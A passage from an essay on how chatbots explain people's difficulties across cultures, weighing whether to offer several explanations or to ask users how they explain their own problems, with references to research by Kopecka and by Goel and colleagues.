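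For many questions about people, however, more than one answer can be true. The student could have failed the exam for several reasons at once, and a chatbot that has never met the student can't know how much each mattered. Offering several explanations seems the best of the three proposals for such questions. Kopecka and colleagues' participants preferred explanations that combined two kinds of reason, at least from a household robot. But chatbots already tend to give lists, and a list of eight reasons doesn't help a reader if it leaves out the one her family would think of first. Developers can only find out what is missing by asking people in different places.

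A chatbot can also ask readers how they explain their own difficulties before offering an explanation. Goel and colleagues point out that guidelines for mental health care across cultures tell clinicians to do this with patients. For example, a chatbot could ask the woman who lives with her in-laws what she thinks is wearing her out. That takes one extra message, and the model doesn't have to guess what people from her country believe.
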